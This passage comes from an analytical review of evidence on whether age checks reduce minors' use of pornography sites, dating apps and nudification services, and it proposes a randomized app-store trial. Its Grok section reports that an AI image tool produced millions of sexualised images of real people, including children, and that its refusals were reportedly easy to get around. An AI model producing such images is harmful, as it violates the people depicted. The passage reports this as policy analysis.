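Time spent on all adult sites, including more than 200,000 smaller ones, fell by 8%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 11%. XVideos and XNXX were still open, so people didn't need to move to obscure sites, and the data showed no sign that they did so in large numbers.

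Brown and colleagues attribute the 30 hours in the second row to VPNs, but this probably overstates VPN use. Comscore doesn't record whether a VPN is on, so they counted all remaining time on restricted sites as VPN use. That is reasonable for Pornhub, which blocked everyone in most of these states. But more than half of the remaining time was on other restricted sites, where time fell by only about 22%. Some of those sites let adults in after an age check, so part of this time could come from people who had legally proved their age. The researchers consider these sites unimportant because Pornhub accounts for "the vast majority" of time on complying sites, but its share in their data was only 59%. They also decided which sites complied partly by testing them in May 2026, well after the browsing data end, so some sites may not have restricted access during the study.

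Even so, the result shows that traffic data can greatly overstate a fall in viewing. If all 30 hours were VPN use, someone who located visitors by network address would have counted them as lost along with the 10 that really ended, and reported a fall of 40%, four times the true figure. The gap is probably smaller in Britain, where adults have less need of a VPN because they can pass a check, but Ofcom's figure of a one-third fall may still overstate the drop in viewing.

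The panel also has weaknesses. It doesn't record private browsing, which 52% of British pornography users told Ofcom they always use to view pornography. Computers make up 87% of the panel's devices, while Pornhub says 92% of its American visits come from phones and tablets. The analysis stops about two months after each block, so it can't show whether the reduction lasted.

### What the American data say about minors

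Comscore's panel has no devices owned by minors, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect signs of how the laws affected them, and found two that conflict. People aged 18 to 24 reduced their time on pornography sites less than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. If teenagers behave like young adults, the laws affected them less than they affected most people. But time fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without, and some of the visitors on those computers may have been children who gave up.

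Both differences are barely statistically significant, and each has other explanations. For instance, parents may react to a block differently from other adults. The researchers rightly call this evidence inconclusive. Time on pornography sites fell by 15% or less in every group they examined, so the laws could have kept most minors away only if minors behaved very differently from all of these groups.

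Minors may have responded differently from adults. In Louisiana, only adults could prove they were old enough and continue to the site. A 10-year-old is also less likely than an adult to have a VPN. But a minor refused by one site has more reason than an adult to look for another, because they can't get in by showing a document.

### Dating apps: no visible change

Dating apps provide the only before-and-after figures here for older teenagers. In May 2025, 12% of British internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most widely used dating apps. The figure was also 12% in December, five months after the new duties began. Both figures come from a panel run by the research company Ipsos that tracks what people do on their devices. In December, visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app, depending on the app, which is far too long for someone stuck at an age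 check.

Ofcom concludes that the checks seem to have had little impact on older teenagers, but the samples are too small to be sure. Ipsos tracked 193 teenagers in May and 118 in December, so 12% in December is about 14 people. The margin of error on the change is about seven percentage points either way, so the true share could have fallen or risen by more than half.

The long visits are better evidence that something was wrong, and Ofcom found likely causes when it examined four dating services. Most relied on face scans without a challenge age, which accept a large share of 17-year-olds, and two had no liveness detection. Fewer than 0.04% of the users who completed a check were later identified as minors. Hardly any minors may have got in, but given the Ipsos figures, it is more likely that the services rarely noticed them. The services have since begun to add challenge ages and liveness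 detection, so figures for late 2026 would show whether better checks make a difference.

Teenagers also have more reason to get past an age check on a dating app than on a pornography site. Pornography sites are much alike, so moving to another one is easier than fooling a check, but a dating app is useful only if the people someone wants to meet are on it.

### One service and the whole sector

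Ofcom considers age checks effective at an individual service that sets them up properly, but not yet across the pornography sector, because users move to sites without them.

There is fairly good evidence that age checks reduce use of individual services. Traffic fell on the sites that introduced checks, the five children who took part in both studies almost stopped visiting Pornhub, and searches for Pornhub halved in American states where it closed or checked age. The dating apps suggest that it matters whether the checks are done properly.

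The effect across the sector depends on what people do after a site refuses them:

share of minors kept from pornography = share refused × share of those who then give up

If every site with an age check refused 95% of minors, but half of those refused then found a site without one, the checks would keep 47.5% of minors from pornography. Even perfect checks would raise that only to 50%. Reducing the number of sites without checks, or making them harder to find, would help much more.

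In the tracking study, about half of the children under 15 who opened a pornography site opened only sites with checks. If the checks stopped all of them, and none had opened those sites by accident, the checks kept about half of these children from seeing pornography on such sites. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the study couldn't show whether a child got past a check. It also leaves out children who no longer try to open these sites, because tracking software can't identify them.

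Teenagers also watch pornography on social media. Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 American survey in which 44% of the teenagers who deliberately watched pornography did so weekly on pornography sites, and 38% weekly on social media. Internet Matters told Ofcom that exposure to pornography among British children aged 9 to 17 had increased since the duties began, even though most other kinds of harmful content had become slightly less common.

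Ofcom has been trying to close the gap by acting against sites without checks. By July 2026 it had opened investigations into 88 adult services, and 73% of these had introduced a check or blocked British visitors. But Ofcom estimates that people in Britain visit about 20,000 pornography services, too many to investigate one at a time, so it has concentrated on the riskiest sites and those gaining visitors. It also wants search engines, app stores and device makers to do more. Brown and colleagues point out that a check built into the device would still work when the user turns on a VPN, but would not stop anyone from moving to a site that ignores it.

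## Do age checks reduce minors' misuse of image generators and nudification services?

Nobody knows, because no published study seems to have measured how many minors make or appear in sexual images created with these tools before and after an age check began. A web search for "effect of age verification on minors' use of nudify apps study before and after" found none, and neither did a similar search of arXiv, an archive of research papers, for work from 2025 onwards. These searches were thin and left out PubMed, the main database of medical research, so a study could exist there.

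The closest evidence comes from a few cases in which a regulator acted against a nudification service. Most of the operators responded by blocking all users in the regulator's country, at least temporarily.

### Undress.cc blocks Britain

In May 2025 Ofcom began investigating Itai Tech, whose nudification site Undress.cc appeared to have no effective age check. The company soon blocked visitors with UK IP addresses. Ofcom (2025) took the block into account in November when it fined the company £50,000, plus £5,000 for not answering a request for information on time. By then Itai Tech had applied to be removed from the UK company register, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*. The company paid the fines, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) makes no finding on whether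 the company is still complying.

This outcome doesn't show how well an age check would have worked. An age check succeeds if it refuses minors and accepts adults, but Itai Tech blocked British users of all ages. Even if no British minor ever used Undress.cc again, that would show that the threat of a fine can make an operator withdraw, not that a face scan would have kept minors out.

The block may well have protected more people than an age check would have, because it also applied to adults. But nobody has published figures on where the site's British users went, and more than 160 nudification sites were still open to them almost a year later.

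Leaving the UK market also cost Itai Tech little. Ofcom fined AVS £1 million and another pornography company, Kick Online Entertainment, £800,000 for failures with age checks. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* attributes Itai Tech's much smaller fine largely to its decision to block UK users. An operator who expects the same treatment has little reason to pay for face scans.

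An operator can lift such a block just as easily. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026) explains that Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site only while the site is breaking the law. A site that has blocked British users is not breaking it, so Ofcom can't get an order in advance in case the site returns. Fines are a weak threat too. By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and Itai Tech accounted for £55,000 of the £135,000 collected.

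### Seven services in Australia

The Australian cases began with a different complaint, that people were using a British company's nudification services to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. The online safety regulator, eSafety, warned the company in September 2025. Its three services had about 100,000 Australian visits a month, and one offered an option for "schoolgirl" images. The company withdrew all three from Australia in November. eSafety said it believed the withdrawal would have "a tangible impact" on the number of children who fall victim, but it has not published a count of victims from before or after.

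The three services later returned under a new owner, with mandatory age checks. This is the closest case to a natural experiment, because the same services were first open, then closed, then open only to people who passed a check. eSafety could ask the owner how many visitors start, fail and pass the check each month. Those figures would add to what is known now, but they wouldn't show where visitors who didn't pass went instead.

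Their return also means that adults can use these services on other people's photographs again.

In May 2026 eSafety took its first action under the new codes that require age checks. It gave a provider in Argentina, which had ignored earlier approaches, 14 days to introduce the checks. In June three services, apparently this provider's, closed to Australians until they have suitable checks. Visitors can still open the front pages, but eSafety says the content is blurred and nobody can log in. Another provider promised to comply within three weeks. This meant that the seven nudification services Australians used most had all withdrawn or taken steps to comply, according to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*.

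Some users of the first three services may have moved to the Argentine one. eSafety (2026) reports that the Argentine service's Australian traffic had risen sharply over six months, to nearly 40,000 visits in March, and the first three services withdrew during roughly the same period. Even if all those visits came from their former users, they would replace no more than 40% of the 100,000 visits the three services had lost. Other services could have picked up more. The Argentine service could also have grown for unrelated reasons, as another nudification site, Clothoff, did worldwide in 2025. Outsiders can't check, because eSafety doesn't name the services, to avoid advertising them.

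Global traffic figures are too coarse to show whether Australian use fell. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading nudification sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The 100,000 Australian visits would be about 1% of that, so losing all of them could easily go unnoticed in the total.

The two counts by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) cannot establish a trend. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found 20.7 million monthly visits to 31 sites in May 2025. ISD's 2026 figure of 40 million covers 181 sites and counts visitors instead of visits.

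### Grok: payment instead of an age check

Grok is the largest known case of an image tool producing sexual pictures of real people. Its owner first responded by charging for image generation. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok's public account to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between 31 December and 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

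The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at three million by including men and children. Its definition covers anyone in underwear or swimwear, and Grok usually refused full nudity, so most of these images were not nudes. In a random sample of 20,000 images, the group found 101 sexualised images of children, and from that estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

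These estimates show how much abuse an open tool can produce in a few days, but they don't include the ages of the people who made the requests, so we can't tell from them how much came from minors.

| January 2026 | New limit on Grok's account on X | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | Only paying users can make or edit images | Undress people as a paying user, or use Grok's own app without a subscription |
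| About the 15th | No edits that put real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users | Put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, or make sexual images in the app and on the website |

The paywall significantly reduced the number of images on X, according to Conger and colleagues, though they give no figure. Such a fall could happen even if payment did little to separate minors from adults. Suppose a free tool has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and that once it charges, 4% of the adults and 2% of the minors pay. It keeps 36,000 adults and 2,000 minors. Losing 98% of minors would be an excellent result for an age check, but the tool has also lost 96% of adults. The charge has mostly removed people who didn't care enough to pay, and the 2,000 minors who did pay can make whatever the adults can.

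Those figures are invented and based on the assumption that nobody has a free alternative. But Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that Grok's users still had its separate app.

The second limit, a refusal that applied regardless of the user's age or whether they paid, worked in part. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, while TechSpot (2026) mentions reports that the limit was easy to get around. Neither source measured how often it failed. In later tests, which the Tech Transparency Project published in April, the Grok app refused every attempt to undress a woman.

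Governments mostly acted against the tool and its owner, not its underage users. Besides the blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia, three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores, as Baker Botts notes. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January that was still running in October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that X fixed a flaw in its age checks that, in certain circumstances, let users who had not proved their age open pornography that should have been restricted. Ofcom says the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and it is now focusing on whether X protected people from illegal content. It has made no finding on X's duties to protect children, so the episode has produced no official judgment on age checks.

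The limits came too late for the people already depicted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X on 15 January, and that some stayed available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone.

### What carries over from pornography sites

Evidence from pornography sites is a fair guide to what happens when a teenager meets an age check on an image generator or nudification service, because a face scan makes the same mistakes on any site and a refused teenager can look for another site in the same way. The evidence is a much poorer guide to how much harm the check prevents.

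Studies of pornography measure visits and hours, which roughly track a viewer's exposure. For fake nudes, the number of people depicted is a better measure, because one successful attempt can harm the person depicted for years. Suppose 100 boys would each make ten fakes of one classmate, a different one for each boy, and an age check cuts the number of images by 80%. If every boy still makes two, there are as many victims as before. If 80 boys give up and the other 20 carry on, there are 80 fewer. Traffic counts could be identical in both cases.

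Demand for nudification apps probably also differs from demand for pornography in a way that favours age checks. Many people watch pornography regularly, so they have a reason to find a lasting way around the checks. A teenager who wants to try a nudification app on a dare may lose interest when asked for a selfie. Steel's survey of American teenagers described much of their use as "exploratory rather than habitual", according to Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one third of teens*. That survey's usage rates are hard to believe, but curiosity and dares were also among the reasons people gave Thorn. Someone who wants revenge on a classmate is likely to be more persistent and may also do the most harm.

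It is less clear whether minors refused by a nudification website have more or fewer alternatives than those refused by a pornography site. People in Britain visit about 20,000 pornography services, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 nudification websites, the largest of which had 9 million monthly visitors. A regulator may be able to deal with that few websites, and eSafety reached the seven services Australians used most in about nine months. But face-swap apps, messaging bots and downloadable models can also make nude images, and a regulator would struggle to list them all. If good age checks on the websites led minors to use these tools instead, the number of victims might hardly change.

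Operators also have different reasons to comply. A large pornography site can keep its lawful business with adults after it installs an age check, but a nudification service no longer has a lawful business to protect in Britain and the EU.

### Other ways to reduce the harm

Most of the alternatives stop adults as well as minors, but few have measured effects.

| Measure | Does it also stop adults? | Best available measurement |
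|---|---|---|
| Age check | No | None on an image tool |
| Refusing sexual edits of real people | Yes | Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis, but still made leotards |
| Blocking or banning a service | Yes | At least six services withdrew from Australia, three of which returned; users' later behaviour unknown |
| Removal from app stores and their search results | Yes | Simple searches found nudifying apps in March 2026 but none in June |
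| Removal from web search | Yes | None |
| Cutting off payment | Yes | None |

For general tools, the strongest case is for refusal, because it protects the person in the photograph no matter who makes the request. But refusal depends on the company's cooperation, and makers of dedicated nudification services have no reason to cooperate. Offlimits tried several of these services in 2025, and most accepted photographs of minors. A few displayed a message that the service was not suitable for such pictures.

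Bans and lawsuits have closed individual services without visibly shrinking the market. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Eleven months later, Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that some sites had closed but the industry as a whole had adapted (*AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*). The lawsuits may still have slowed the market's growth.

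Australia no longer relies only on age checks. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that eSafety can order the removal or blocking of any app or website that people mainly use to make fake nudes. This power should also cover the three services that returned with age checks.

**App stores** offer the clearest before-and-after comparison, although it concerns searches, not use. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found more than 100 nudifying apps in the Apple and Google stores, with over 700 million downloads in total, many of them presumably for innocent purposes. In May, Google disabled searches for "nudify" after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, whose article To Vima carried, and Apple did the same at about that time. This is consistent with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue finding no such apps in June. But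 blocking a search term doesn't remove the apps, and a teenager with a link or a different search term could still get one. Removing the apps works better. Apple took down 15 after the Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg News pointed them out, which suggests that its own checks had not been thorough.

Removing nudification sites from web search results could do more to stop newcomers than established users. Direct visits account for 52% of the traffic to the ten largest sites, so at least half of that traffic would be unaffected for now. Newcomers, though, have to learn of a site before they can type its address, and about half of the young people in Thorn's survey who had made nudified images had found their tool through a search engine. More had found it on social media. Indicator counted over 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, and stopping those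 might prevent more impulsive use than any age check.

Payment companies could cut off the operators' income. The apps in Apple's and Google's stores had earned $117 million, from which the two companies usually take a commission. Cutting off payments would at first do little to stop a teenager who needs only the free images, but a service without income may soon close.

On a general image tool, an age check is most useful as a backup for when a refusal fails.

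### A study that could settle the question

The most practical experiment would involve app stores, because an age check there covers many tools at once and needs the cooperation of only two companies. Apple and Google could require proof of age to download face-swap and image-generation apps, starting in 20 randomly chosen American states and adding another 20 six months later. During those six months, the second group would serve as the comparison. The trial should exclude dedicated nudification apps, because the stores ought to remove them everywhere and leaving them up for research would be indefensible.

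Researchers would survey teenagers in all 40 states before the start, after six months and after a year. If the check works, the rate should fall in the first group by the six-month survey and in the other group by the one-year survey.

The main outcome should be the share of 13- to 17-year-olds who have made a sexual image of a real person with any tool in the past six months. Thorn's question about ever having done so would not work, because a teenager who made a fake last year will answer yes however good the new check is. The measure should include every tool because a fall in app use could reflect a move to websites. The survey should also cover how many people each teenager has depicted and whether anyone has depicted them. Teenagers should answer anonymously at school, without a parent nearby.

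eSafety's evaluation of the Australian social media ban shows why the choice of outcome matters. Between late 2025 and spring 2026, the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. But 81.5% had still used such a platform in the previous four weeks, EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports. A study that asked only about accounts would have made the ban look much more effective. The ban also began everywhere on the same day, so there was no comparison group.

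Suppose 1% of teenagers make such an image in a typical six months, and the check halves that. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700 teenagers

or about 9,300 in both groups. That assumes that teenagers in one state are no more alike than teenagers in different states. If they are more alike, because of local laws or a local craze, each extra interview in the same state adds less information. The required sample then grows by a factor of

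1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of teenagers surveyed per state and *ρ* is the share of the variation in their answers that lies between states.

| Variation between states (*ρ*) | Teenagers needed in each survey |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,300 |
| 0.1% | 12,200 |
| 0.2% | 17,500 |
| 0.5% | No number is enough |

In the last row, 20 states per group are too few, however many teenagers the researchers interview in each. They would estimate *ρ* from the first survey, before the companies change anything. If it were high, the trial would need to use smaller areas, such as counties, so that there were more of them. Comparing each state with its own earlier rate would also help.

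An effective age check could look useless if app makers also used it in the comparison states, because the difference between the groups would shrink. Georgia Tech researchers found signs that pornography sites which adopt age checks may use them even in states that don't require them. To detect this among apps, testers should try to download and use them in every state each month. They should also record which apps have disappeared from a state altogether. Otherwise the study would repeat the problem with Undress.cc and attribute the effect of a withdrawal to the age check.
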